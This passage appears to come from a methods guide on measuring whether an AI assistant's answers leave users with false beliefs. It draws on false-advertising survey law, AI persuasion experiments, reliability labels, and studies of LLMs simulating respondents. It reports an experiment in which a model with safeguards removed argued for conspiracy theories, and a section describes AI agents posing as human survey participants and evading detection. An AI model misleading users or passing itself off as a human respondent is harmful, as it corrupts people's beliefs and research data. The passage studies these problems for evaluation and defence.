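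Only two of the ten advertisements were significantly misleading when compared with no advertisement, but six were when compared with the corrected versions. These counts are rough because the groups were small. Each original or corrected version had only 16 to 26 viewers, and the groups that saw no advertisement had 15 to 46 people. With 20 people in each group, a difference usually has to be around 30 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Averaged over all ten products, 62% of people held the false belief without seeing the advertisement, 80% after the original and 50% after the corrected version, so more than two of the advertisements probably increased false beliefs.

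Russo and colleagues report the granola result as statistically significant, but their published figures imply 14 of 17 people compared with 9 of 16, which gives a p-value of about 0.10 on a standard two-sided test. The evidence for the Carlton result is much stronger.

Advertisers may object that a comparison with a corrected version makes them responsible for educating the public. Russo and colleagues reply that regulators often have good reason to require extra information, such as a warning about a drug, and that whether to require it depends on how much harm the false belief does. The objection is weaker for AI assistants than for advertisers, because people ask assistants whether a supplement works but don't turn to Carlton's ads for a fair comparison of cigarettes.

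### What a control should keep and what it should remove

Diamond and colleagues advise choosing a control that matches the disputed message as closely as possible, except for the disputed feature. Russo and colleagues checked this by asking about a legitimate claim in each advertisement. On average, 73% of people answered correctly after seeing the original, and the same share did after seeing the corrected version, compared with 44% of those who saw neither. So the corrections removed some false beliefs without weakening the rest of the message. In the supplement experiment, researchers could ask both groups of readers how much longer people in the trial slept than before. If those who read the full answer did much worse on that question, the added sentence would have changed more than intended.

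A control that removes too much usually inflates the net rate. If the control answer said nothing about the trial, the net rate would include the effect of the 20-minute figure, which was true, as well as the effect of omitting the placebo result. A control can also differ in an irrelevant way that affects people's answers. In a trademark case that Diamond and colleagues cite, a court noted that "Baltimore Horses" was a less attractive name for a sports team than "Baltimore Colts". If people tend to find attractive names more familiar, that alone could produce a difference.

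A control that removes too little hides the effect. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a dispute over advertisements saying that Lean Cuisine frozen meals always had "less than 1 gram of sodium". Sodium is usually measured in milligrams, and a footnote explained that a gram is 1,000 milligrams. The FTC complained that the claim made the meals seem low in sodium. Stouffer's survey used the advertisement without the challenged claims as a control. The judge thought that what was left, including its theme of sensible, healthy eating, still suggested low sodium, and called it "a control that assured the outcome". The slanted information cards in DeepMind's manipulation experiments had a similar drawback because they also pushed people towards one side.

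Andrews and Maronick compare three kinds of control advertisement, each of which has a rough equivalent for chatbots.

| Control advertisement | Main weakness | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The same advertisement without the claim | The claim may run through the whole advertisement, leaving little behind | The same answer with one passage changed |
| A different advertisement for the same brand | It may differ in many other ways, and the brand's image may carry the claim | An answer from the same assistant to another question |
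| No advertisement | People may have seen the campaign before the survey | No answer |

Sometimes the brand name is part of the claim. In a case about Aspercreme, a cream that contained no aspirin, 17% of people who saw its commercial named aspirin as an ingredient. Removing the name would have left very little to test, so the control was a commercial for a competing product, Mobisyl. Of the people who saw that commercial, 1% named aspirin.

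Earlier exposure is a harder problem because it can raise the control group's rate. Kraft's campaign for its cheese slices reached 95% of Americans an average of nine times in 1985. Researchers used a different Kraft advertisement as the control, and between 0% and 30% of the people who saw it gave answers that matched the challenged claim, compared with 47% to 74% for the challenged advertisements. Some of the control group may have remembered the campaign. The judge accepted testimony that, for this reason, the difference was the minimum share of people who would take the claim from the advertisement. Similarly, if people in the control group have already had the misleading answer from a popular assistant at home, the net rate will understate how many people the assistant has misled.

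Diamond and colleagues suggest using more than one control group when it isn't clear which part of a message misled people, such as a graph or the announcer's words. For the supplement, a fourth group could read a version that omits the 20-minute claim but says nothing about a placebo. If 45% of them still held the false belief, the claim would have contributed little, and something else, perhaps an enthusiastic tone, would be the more likely cause. Russo and colleagues call this kind of correction "uninformative". They expect it to reduce false beliefs less than telling people the truth would, which makes it a more cautious test.

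### Control questions

Researchers can also put a control in the questionnaire itself by asking everyone an extra question whose answer the researchers already know. DuPont used this method to defend its Teflon trademark, which it could have lost if the public had come to use "Teflon" as an ordinary word for a type of product. The survey asked people to classify a series of names as brand names or common names. Diamond and colleagues report that 68% called Teflon a brand name, compared with 75% for Jell-O, a recognised trademark, and 13% for aspirin, a common name. The results for Jell-O and aspirin showed that people understood the task and gave the court something to compare the 68% with, and DuPont kept the trademark.

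Advertising researchers sometimes subtract the percentage who choose a control answer from their results, though nobody did this in the Teflon survey. IMS gives the example of a survey about why people bought a product. If 25% of them choose a real feature and 4% choose "the product comes in a cardboard box", the net figure is 21%. The 4% is an estimate of how many people will choose an answer regardless of what it says.

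A control question should be plausible for the product but unrelated to the disputed claim. In the Lean Cuisine case, the FTC accepted a question about sugar as a control for the one about sodium. It disapproved of controls that people easily confuse with something in the advertisement, as they do with fat and cholesterol. For the supplement answer, "Does it help people fall asleep faster?" would be a poor control because the answer might have led people to believe that it does, in which case subtracting the control result would remove part of the effect being measured.

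Control questions don't require a second group, and they are a useful check on whether participants are paying attention. But they are a poor substitute for a control group because they don't account for what people already believed. Suppose 12% of those who read the misleading answer say that the supplement improves memory, which the answer never mentioned. Subtracting this from the 46% who say it helps people sleep gives 34 points, more than double the 16 points found by comparing readers with people who read nothing. The subtraction corrects for some guessing and carelessness, but not for the belief that the supplement helps people sleep, which was common before anyone read the answer.

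### Measuring the same people twice

Rating beliefs before and after a conversation makes small effects easier to detect, but people's answers can change between the two ratings for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

One such reason is regression to the mean. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues studied people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them qualified only because they happened to rate their belief higher than usual that day. Their second rating would probably have been lower even if the AI had said nothing about the theory.

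The control group in the second experiment, which discussed something unrelated with the AI, shows how much this mattered.

| Outcome | Conversation about the theory | Unrelated conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in belief | 14.6 points | 1.4 points | 13.2 points |
| Moved from above the midpoint to below it | 23.1% | 1.5% | 21.6 percentage points |

Regression to the mean doesn't explain most of the change. People were more likely to drop out of the conversation about the theory (5.1%) than the unrelated one (2.4%), which could have biased the comparison if those who left were the ones the AI was failing to persuade. Costello and colleagues therefore recalculated the result assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind. The effect was still about 12.5 points.

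This comparison measures the effect of a conversation about the theory relative to a conversation about something else. Like the comparison with no supplement answer, it doesn't show which part of the message was responsible. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* was better suited to that question. It had no untreated group and compared the standard conversation with versions that changed one feature at a time. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version.

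But besides leaving out the evidence, the AI told many more stories and made more appeals to empathy, for example by asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. The 7-point gap therefore reflects the change in style as well as the loss of evidence. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction changed several things at once. Creating a control by giving a model a different prompt is likely to cause this problem, because the model tends to replace what it leaves out with something else. For a fixed text like the supplement answer, editing the one relevant sentence by hand is much safer.

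### An experiment without an untreated group

Costello and colleagues used a different comparison in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. In the first, 1,092 people who were unsure about a theory talked with a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points among those randomly assigned to hear arguments for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points among those assigned to hear arguments against it. There was no untreated group, because earlier experiments, including *Just the Facts*, had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic.

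The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is good evidence that the AI's arguments affected what people believed. Both groups rated their belief twice and talked to an AI about the same kind of subject, so any drift that affected them equally cancels out. The experiment shows less clearly how far each side's arguments moved people from where they would otherwise have ended up, because the control group comes from the *Just the Facts* experiments. People in those experiments started with an average belief of about 81, while people in this one had to start between 25 and 75.

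Drift of a point or two would hardly affect the conclusion that AI can increase belief in conspiracy theories, but it matters more for the conclusion that the AI was about equally good at promoting and debunking them. Suppose belief would have fallen by 1.4 points without any arguments, as it did in *Just the Facts*. In that case, the AI raised belief by 13.6 + 1.4 = 15.0 points when promoting, and lowered it by only 12.1 − 1.4 = 10.7 points when debunking. The researchers estimated the advantage for promotion at 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to 4.0, so it could easily have been due to chance. Drift of 1.4 points would raise the estimate to 4.3 and the interval to between 1.9 and 6.8, making the advantage statistically significant.

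Nobody knows whether people who are unsure about a theory drift in this way. Their belief may not drift at all, or it may drift upwards, which would favour debunking instead. Even a fairly small untreated group would have helped settle the question.

### The ethics of misleading participants

These experiments deliberately gave people false beliefs, which needs some justification. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the conspiracy experiments as exempt. Participants agreed beforehand to a statement that the information they saw might not be accurate. Afterwards, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then had a second conversation with a new AI, which was given the transcript of the first and instructed to rebut each false claim.

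After this corrective debriefing, belief in the theory was 19.2 points lower than just after the first conversation and 5.8 points lower than at the start. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Nearly all of the theories were false, so participants' beliefs about them were, on average, more accurate at the end than at the start.

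That is reassuring, but the fall is an average, and some people may have remained more convinced than they were at the start. People also gave their final rating soon after confirming that they had probably seen false claims, and some may have lowered it because that seemed the sensible response. An exploratory analysis also found that arguing for one theory had increased belief in others that the AI never discussed, and the debriefing wasn't designed to correct those beliefs.

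The supplement answer contains no false claims, so a debriefing that rebuts false claims would not help. In *Changing False Beliefs from Repeated Advertising*, Johar and Roggeveen (2007) tested whether people's belief in a correction depends on how closely its details match those of the original claim. They varied the match by having the advertisement either state the claim or imply it. For the supplement, researchers should correct the conclusion directly by telling people that the supplement worked no better than a placebo. They should then repeat the question about the placebo to check that people have understood, and refund the $3 to anyone who bought the supplement.

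Consent could also be more explicit without necessarily spoiling the experiment. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them. A warning that the AI may mislead participants could have a larger effect, so it would be worth testing one on a small group before deciding that vague consent is necessary.

The harm depends on how many people are misled and on the subject. With the invented figures, the misleading answer would give about 48 of its 300 readers (16%) a false belief they would not otherwise have held, probably for only a few minutes. For a safe sleep supplement, that harm seems small enough to accept in order to find out whether an assistant is misleading its users. It would be much harder to justify if the answer might lead someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine before they were debriefed.

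## Who is asked and what they are shown

Even with well-chosen control groups, the experiment with 900 readers of the supplement answer could give a poor estimate of how many users the assistant misleads. The 900 readers may differ from those users, and people may read an answer differently when a researcher asks them to read it than when they asked the question themselves.

### The universe and the sample

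In survey research, the universe is the population whose beliefs are at issue, and the sampling frame is the list or other source from which researchers draw participants. A frame may leave out part of the universe or include people who don't belong to it. Leaving people out is usually worse, because researchers can often identify and drop outsiders but can't recover answers from people they never asked.

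Diamond and colleagues advise judges to exclude a survey if its participants don't substantially reflect the population it is meant to study. They cite *Kwan Software Engineering v. Foray Technologies* (2014), a case about software that police departments use for digital evidence. The survey in that case should have covered people who might buy such software, but it covered people who merely used photographs in their police work and had no influence on the purchase.

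In the Lean Cuisine case, each side criticized the other's choice of survey population. Andrews and Maronick report that the FTC surveyed women aged 25 to 54 who did most of their household's food shopping, had recently bought a frozen meal and were not on a medically supervised diet. Stouffer objected that this excluded many of its customers. The judge called the women "the bull's eye of the target" and accepted the survey because there was no evidence that the excluded customers would have answered differently. Excluding people on supervised diets still seems doubtful, since a false belief about sodium is most dangerous for someone whose doctor has told them to eat less salt.

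In a probability sample, every member of the population being studied has a known chance of selection. If 20% of 400 randomly chosen dentists hold a false belief, the share among all dentists is probably within 4 percentage points of 20%. Most surveys in false advertising suits use volunteers from online panels instead. Panel companies can match their volunteers to the public on age, sex and income, but not on traits that nobody measured.

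Random assignment makes the test group and the control group resemble each other, but not the wider population. Diamond and colleagues think volunteers are generally adequate for comparing groups, unless some trait changes how strongly people react to the message.

In the supplement experiment, sleeping badly could be such a trait. Suppose that a quarter of the participants sleep badly, and that leaving out the placebo result misleads a net 40% of them but only 24% of the rest. The overall net rate is (0.25 × 40) + (0.75 × 24) = 28 points, the figure in the earlier example. If bad sleepers make up 80% of the people who really ask an assistant about sleep supplements, the net rate among those users is (0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 24) = 36.8 points. Researchers could reweight their results to get this figure if they had asked participants about sleep, though it would depend mostly on the 75 bad sleepers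 in each group of 300. Without that question, they could not tell that 28 was too low.

### Users and crowd workers

Many experiments on AI persuasion recruit from platforms such as Prolific, where people complete studies for pay. These workers are at least familiar with chatbots. In a survey of 2,500 of them in the US, the UK and Canada, about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*).

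A worker paid a few dollars to discuss a sleep supplement has little reason to care whether it works. Someone who has slept badly for months has reason to read the answer carefully, but also to hope for good news. It isn't obvious which matters more, so researchers should recruit some people with a stake in the question and compare them with the rest. The screening question shouldn't give away the topic. It could ask which of six common health complaints, including poor sleep, people have had in the past month.

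Researchers need to recruit vulnerable groups separately. If 2% of an assistant's users have a serious sleep disorder, a representative sample of 300 will include about six of them, too few for a reliable measurement. Researchers can look for such people deliberately, for example through clinics. Statisticians call this purposive sampling, and courts sometimes worry that it lets researchers choose participants who will give the results they want. Results from one country may also not apply in others, as the differences between countries in DeepMind's manipulation study suggest.

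The company that runs an assistant often has the best sampling frame, a list of its own registered users. Diamond and colleagues see no reason to avoid probability sampling when such a list exists. A feedback button under each answer is a poor substitute because the people who press it select themselves, and a large number of responses doesn't fix this. When the National Geographic Society invited visitors to its website to take a survey, it received 50,000 responses, but the Canadian respondents differed markedly from those in a proper national survey.

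### Reading conditions

Researchers also have to decide how much of the message to show, how often, and whether people can look at it while they answer. Langton (1990), in *The Effect of Market Research Evidence in Deceptive Advertising Litigation*, reviewed decisions from the United States, Australia and New Zealand and concluded that courts gave most weight to tests with artificial viewing conditions and forced-choice questions. Artificial conditions ensure that everyone sees the message, but they can also make people notice details they would normally miss, which matters a great deal when the dispute is about a footnote.

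A survey about a package can show people only the front label or let them examine the whole package. The back can matter in law because some courts use it to interpret an ambiguous front label. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the whole package is the whole window, including the links, any shopping buttons and the warning that the AI can make mistakes. Participants should see the window at its normal size and on the kind of device they normally use.

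Repetition matters more for advertisements, which people see many times, than for an assistant's answer, which they may read once. But someone who uses an assistant every day could get the same misleading claim in several conversations, and a study that shows participants the claim only once would then understate its effect.

Keeping the answer on the screen is a good way to test whether people understand it, but asking from memory is more realistic for beliefs that affect later decisions. Harris, McCoy and colleagues tested memory with invented slogans embedded in a story about someone driving through traffic. Some students read that a product called Eradicold "cures the flu", and others read that it "fights the flu". A similar study could place the answer about a supplement among several others and later ask people what the assistant said about it, because some may remember a comparison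 with a placebo that the assistant never made.

### Footnotes and the PediaSure ruling

A company accused of misleading people often points to a disclaimer. In *Noriega v. Abbott Laboratories*, a federal court in New York considered such a disclaimer in June 2026. Abbott's drink PediaSure carried the words "Clinically Proven† to Help Kids Grow" beside a cartoon giraffe and ruler-like marks. One version of the footnote read "Studied in children at risk for malnutrition". The plaintiff argued that the label led people to think the drink was proven to make children taller.

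The plaintiff's expert ran a conjoint survey to find out how much more people would pay because of the claim, but he left out the footnote. According to *PediaSure “growth” claims might communicate height gain, but price premium theory fails*, a legal blog's account of the ruling, the plaintiff argued that including the footnote would have drawn unnatural attention to it. The judge replied that the expert could have shown it to half the participants, and that by omitting it as inadequate he had "assumed the conclusion that a conjoint survey is meant to prove". The judge excluded the survey, which also did not test the giraffe or the claim about height.

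Abbott's expert showed one group a rotating image of the real package, and another group the same package without the disputed claim and the ruler marks. Of those who saw the real package, 88.7% said they would definitely or probably buy the drink, compared with 90.4% of those who saw the altered one. The judge admitted this survey, but it is weak evidence that the claim didn't matter, because when nine in ten people would buy the drink without the claim, adding it could hardly persuade many more. In Abbott's own survey of more than 500 mothers, the claim had ranked third among 13 statements by how likely it made them to buy.

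The judge also ruled that a jury could find the footnote ineffective just by looking at the package. The claim was larger than the footnote and on the other side of the giraffe, and the footnote didn't explain what a study of children at risk for malnutrition meant for other children. The New York statutes in the case did not require a survey.

The judge's suggestion of showing the footnote to half the participants would work well for AI systems. Suppose a small note under the supplement answer mentions that the trial also had a placebo group. If the false belief is held by 46% of people who see no note, 39% of people shown the note, and 18% of people who read the full answer, the note has removed 7 of the 28 percentage points, or a quarter of the effect.

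The wording has to be tested too. After testing food advertisements, the FTC cautioned that subtle changes in a disclosure's wording or placement could significantly alter how people interpret it. Even a clear disclosure can be useless if readers lack the knowledge to interpret it. Lean Cuisine's footnote correctly converted grams of sodium to milligrams, but the judge thought the figure would have helped consumers little, because the evidence showed that most of them didn't know the recommended daily intake.

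### Warnings about AI persuasion

A chatbot could display a general warning instead of a note about one answer. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants gave their views before and after talking to an AI that tried to change those views. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Randomly chosen participants first read that language models can be inaccurate, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

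Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced belief change by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Adding to the warning which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. Trust in AI in general fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. The pooled estimate is a reduction of 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved 8.4 points on average, so by this calculation the warnings removed about a quarter of the effect. Averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The warnings clearly helped people resist, but the estimate of "roughly half" is less certain than its interval suggests.

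In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference, but that comparison was too small to reliably detect even a halving of the effect.

The political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so a smaller shift in opinion doesn't mean fewer false beliefs. A warning could also make people reject information that is true and complete. Suppose it lowers false belief from 46% to 36% among readers of the misleading supplement answer, but raises it from 18% to 25% among readers of the full one. The warning would then reduce false beliefs overall only if more than about 41% (7/17) of the assistant's answers were misleading. Researchers should therefore test warnings on accurate, complete answers as well as misleading ones.

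### Labels that show how reliable an answer is

A label can in principle avoid that problem by distinguishing good answers from bad ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions came with a confidence label, a confidence percentage, links to sources, or a combination of these.

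Without help, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at an average of 3.78 and incorrect answers at 3.63. One of the incorrect answers gave a starting dose five times too high.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did. This effect did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect answers. If the two effects add up, a label that was always right would have doubled the rating gap between correct and incorrect answers to about 0.3 points, and one that was always wrong would have removed it. The usefulness of a confidence label therefore depends on how well the model can judge its own answers,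 and even a perfect label would have had a small effect here.

Labels and source links would do little to keep the supplement answer from misleading people, because its 20-minute figure is correct. A label would have to reflect the accuracy of both the sentence on the screen and the conclusion people are likely to draw from it.

### When every user gets a different text

Warren and colleagues showed the same few screenshots to thousands of people, as an advertising survey would. This makes sense for an advertisement because the company shows everyone the same thing. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and the answer depends on the user's wording, their earlier questions and some randomness in the model, so an experiment on one answer tests only that answer. To test the assistant, researchers have to treat the whole system as the stimulus, including the model, its standing instructions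 and its search tools.

The questions, like the people, need a defined population and a sampling frame, because "Does this supplement work?" may produce a misleading answer when "Has anyone tested it against a placebo?" does not. Researchers who write the questions themselves are likely to choose ones that produce misleading answers. A random sample of real users' questions is better, though usually only the developer has those questions, and someone has to remove private details. Researchers should also ask the model each question several times, with the settings that users get, and keep every answer, not just the most striking one.

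| What participants get | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer | Researchers can edit one sentence and measure its effect | Other answers, and any follow-up questions |
| A random sample of saved answers | The result applies to the system's answers in general | Follow-up questions, and a match between the reader and the question |
| A live conversation on a set topic | People can ask for what is missing | Control over which sentence has an effect |
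| A live conversation about their own question | People have a real stake | A shared set of facts to ask everyone about |

Fixed and live versions can give different results because, in a live conversation, some users would ask about a placebo and learn the truth, while others would get more reasons to buy. A sensible programme would use live conversations to find out whether the system misleads people and edited answers to find out why.

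When users have live conversations, researchers should compare everyone assigned to one system with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they discussed. Comparing only users who raised a particular topic would lose the benefit of random assignment. For example, users who asked about a placebo may end up with more accurate beliefs, but they may also have been more sceptical to begin with.

Saved answers need wider margins of error because people who read the same answer will tend to react alike. The standard correction is:

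Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people who read each answer, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in readers' beliefs that comes from which answer they read. Suppose each group of 300 reads ten answers, with 30 readers for each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + (29 × 0.05) = 2.45, so the 300 readers provide as much information as about 122 readers (300/2.45) who each read a different answer. The margin of error on the 28-point net rate grows by the square root of 2.45, from 7.1 to 11.1 points. With 100 answers and three readers for each, the margin would be 7.5 points.

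Using more answers is therefore an easy way to make the result more precise. Comparing each answer with an edited version of itself also helps, because much of the variation between answers then cancels out. If everyone in a group reads the same single answer, it is impossible to estimate from the data how much other answers would have differed, and no formula can correct for this.

Rare failures are hard to measure by comparing whole systems, because the comparison needs too many participants. Suppose the assistant leaves out the placebo result in only 2% of its answers. Even if each omission misleads a net 28% of readers, the system's average effect is 0.02 × 28 = 0.56 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 74,000 people in each group, assuming the usual 80% chance of detection and a false-belief rate of 18% among everyone else. It is far cheaper to have an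 automated judge estimate how often the omission occurs across thousands of answers, measure its effect on a few hundred readers, and multiply the two figures. This assumes that people who get the misleading answer in real life react much as the participants did.

All of these results go out of date, because an update to the model or its instructions changes what participants are shown. A study should therefore record the model version and the dates, and researchers should rerun at least part of it after a major update.

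### Lasting beliefs and second opinions

Orchinik and Rand asked people for their views straight after the conversation, as most experiments on AI persuasion do. This timing suits an assistant that displays a button for buying the supplement, because users can buy it immediately. For a slower decision, such as whether to see a doctor about poor sleep, what people believe a week later matters more.

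Such effects can last. Orchinik and Rand cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which participants' conspiracy beliefs were still weaker two months later. The experiment doesn't show that an impression from a single short answer would last as long. People may forget the supplement within days, or they may forget where they heard about it and keep the belief.

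To find out whether a false belief lasts, researchers have to contact participants again. Some won't reply, which biases the comparison if misled people are more or less likely to respond than others. Researchers also can't correct the false belief until after the second survey, so people hold it for longer. For riskier topics, they could instead test how long people remember the full answer, which misleads nobody.

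Users may also check what an assistant tells them. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 1.4% said always and 3.9% said never. The most common methods included searching online and looking at the sources the chatbot gave. These are self-reports, and they don't show how often people check a given answer.

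An experiment that rushes people from the answer to the questions gives them no chance to check the answer, so it may overstate the number misled. But checking works less well against a statement that is true but misleading than against a false one. Someone who looks up the 20-minute figure will find that it is correct, and will learn about the placebo only by reading further.

A developer could measure forgetting and checking together by giving the full answer to a random half of the consenting users who ask about the supplement, then surveying both halves a week later. The developer can't control how carefully people read or who answers the survey, but this design comes closest to measuring how the assistant affects its users' beliefs.

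### AI agents among the participants

Researchers who run online experiments assume their participants are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys with coherent, plausible answers and evaded detection. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a convincing account on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help from agents that complete the whole survey. One coauthor works for Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, but the distinction is useful.

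The best evidence on participants who get help from AI comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 of their Prolific submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these. The researchers couldn't see the workers' use of other AI services, which most of them also used. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but the rate of AI use on a particular task could easily be well above 1%.

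For agents, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on agents, on people they watched in person, and on participants from seven platforms. Five tests worked well:

- typing patterns, such as unusually fast or even keystrokes
- a question that AI can answer but most people can't
- two hidden instructions that only software can read
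- Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks

Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect and 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may be people who pasted text or looked things up. All the AI agents with simple instructions failed. One agent, whose designer knew the tests, passed every test it took, but running it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1.

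That cost may not deter people for long. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three used free models on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. No single check caught all nine agents, but a combination of three would have. One hidden instruction caught five on every run, a record of pasting caught two more, and reCAPTCHA caught the other two. The agents' written answers also differed from people's more than their ratings or timing did. The researchers had not designed the agents to beat these checks, so the combination might fail against someone who did.

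A single check that flags few participants is therefore only mildly reassuring. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), reCAPTCHA flagged 15 of about 1,800 American participants from Prolific, but it missed the free agents in most of Rilla and colleagues' runs. A video test may be stronger. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed such a test, compared with 17% of agents.

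Agents could push the result of a belief experiment up or down. If 10% of participants were agents that gave the same answers whatever they read, the 28-point net rate would fall to about 25 points. But agents might notice the missing placebo group more often than people do, or give whatever answer they think the researchers want.

Live conversations have an advantage here because every message a participant types provides both a written answer and a record of keystrokes. But researchers should make most exclusions before they assign people to groups. Otherwise, if one version of the assistant prompts longer replies, more people in that group may fail the typing test as a result, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

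## Language models standing in for the audience

Measuring what people believe is slow, and comparing whole systems can take tens of thousands of participants. Many evaluators therefore use simulated respondents, which are language models asked to answer as human participants would. They are fast and cheap, and using them avoids leaving people with false beliefs. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) notes that data from people are expensive and that some studies would expose participants to misinformation or hate speech.

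For the supplement answer, the method would work like this:

1. Give a model a role, such as a retired teacher of 68 who sleeps badly.
2. Show it the assistant's answer.
3. Ask whether the supplement works better than a placebo.
4. Score its reply against the truth, and repeat with other roles and with the full answer as a control.

The listener in Abdulhai and colleagues' dialogues was a simulation of this kind, except that another model estimated its beliefs.

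The result is informative only if the model's answers reflect the beliefs people start with and the inferences they draw, without using information people lack. A real reader may already half believe that the supplement works. She may assume that the assistant mentioned the 20 minutes of extra sleep because the supplement caused them, and it may never occur to her that people also sleep longer on a dummy pill. The model has to reproduce all of this from a short description of her.

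### Six models and 391 people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this directly. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, rated their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

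Six models then simulated every participant. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments. It then predicted the person's second rating.

| Model | Average difference (human minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
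| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The average differences in the first column of figures make the models look more accurate than they are on individual ratings, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models, but the last column shows that the models typically missed a person's second rating by most of a step on the scale. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference and the second-largest errors. Pohl and colleagues also found differences on individual topics and sets of comments that cancelled out in the total. This cancelling doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether one particular answer misleads people.

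All six models shared three biases. They generally put too many people in the neutral position and too few at the extremes. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. These frequent, small changes could badly distort a count of people misled. Suppose 100 readers start at "disagree". If 20 move two steps to "agree" and the rest don't move, the average shift is 0.4 steps. If 40 simulated readers instead move one step to "neutral", the average shift is the same, but none of them ends up holding the false belief.

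The third bias was that the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The researchers measured agreement between each person's ranking and the model's on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), and the averages ran from −0.04 to 0.02. These results are a little less damning than they sound, because people disagreed so much about the comments that one person's ranking might not have predicted another's much better. But the models favoured the same comments whichever person they were playing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to find the sentence that misled people.

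The models produced these results when given each person's real first rating. When they had to estimate it from the other details, all six got the distribution of opinions wrong, and their second ratings then differed systematically from people's. The researchers also tested three models without demographic and personality details, which made no consistent difference to accuracy. An evaluator who wants realistic starting beliefs therefore probably has to survey real people first. Surveying a separate group would avoid alerting participants in the main experiment to the question about placebos.

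Models can also react to the wording of a question when people don't. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. People's support fell by similar amounts after reading the comments, 0.43 points in the first group and 0.36 in the second. In Gemini's simulations, it fell by 0.54 points in the first group and 0.05 in the second.

Proma and colleagues found similar results. They had 12 open models simulate the participants in an earlier study, in which 341 people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. On average, the models changed their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more closely in line with the ratings they were shown. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and those of the people it simulated was only 0.31.

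Both studies are limited as evidence about deception, because Pohl and colleagues' topics were matters of opinion and neither study involved a conversation with a chatbot. The Reddit comments may also have been in the models' training data, which would tend to make the simulation look more accurate than it is. Larger models within a family generally made smaller errors, so future models may do better. However, the ranking in the table doesn't simply follow size or recency.

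### A listener who knows too much

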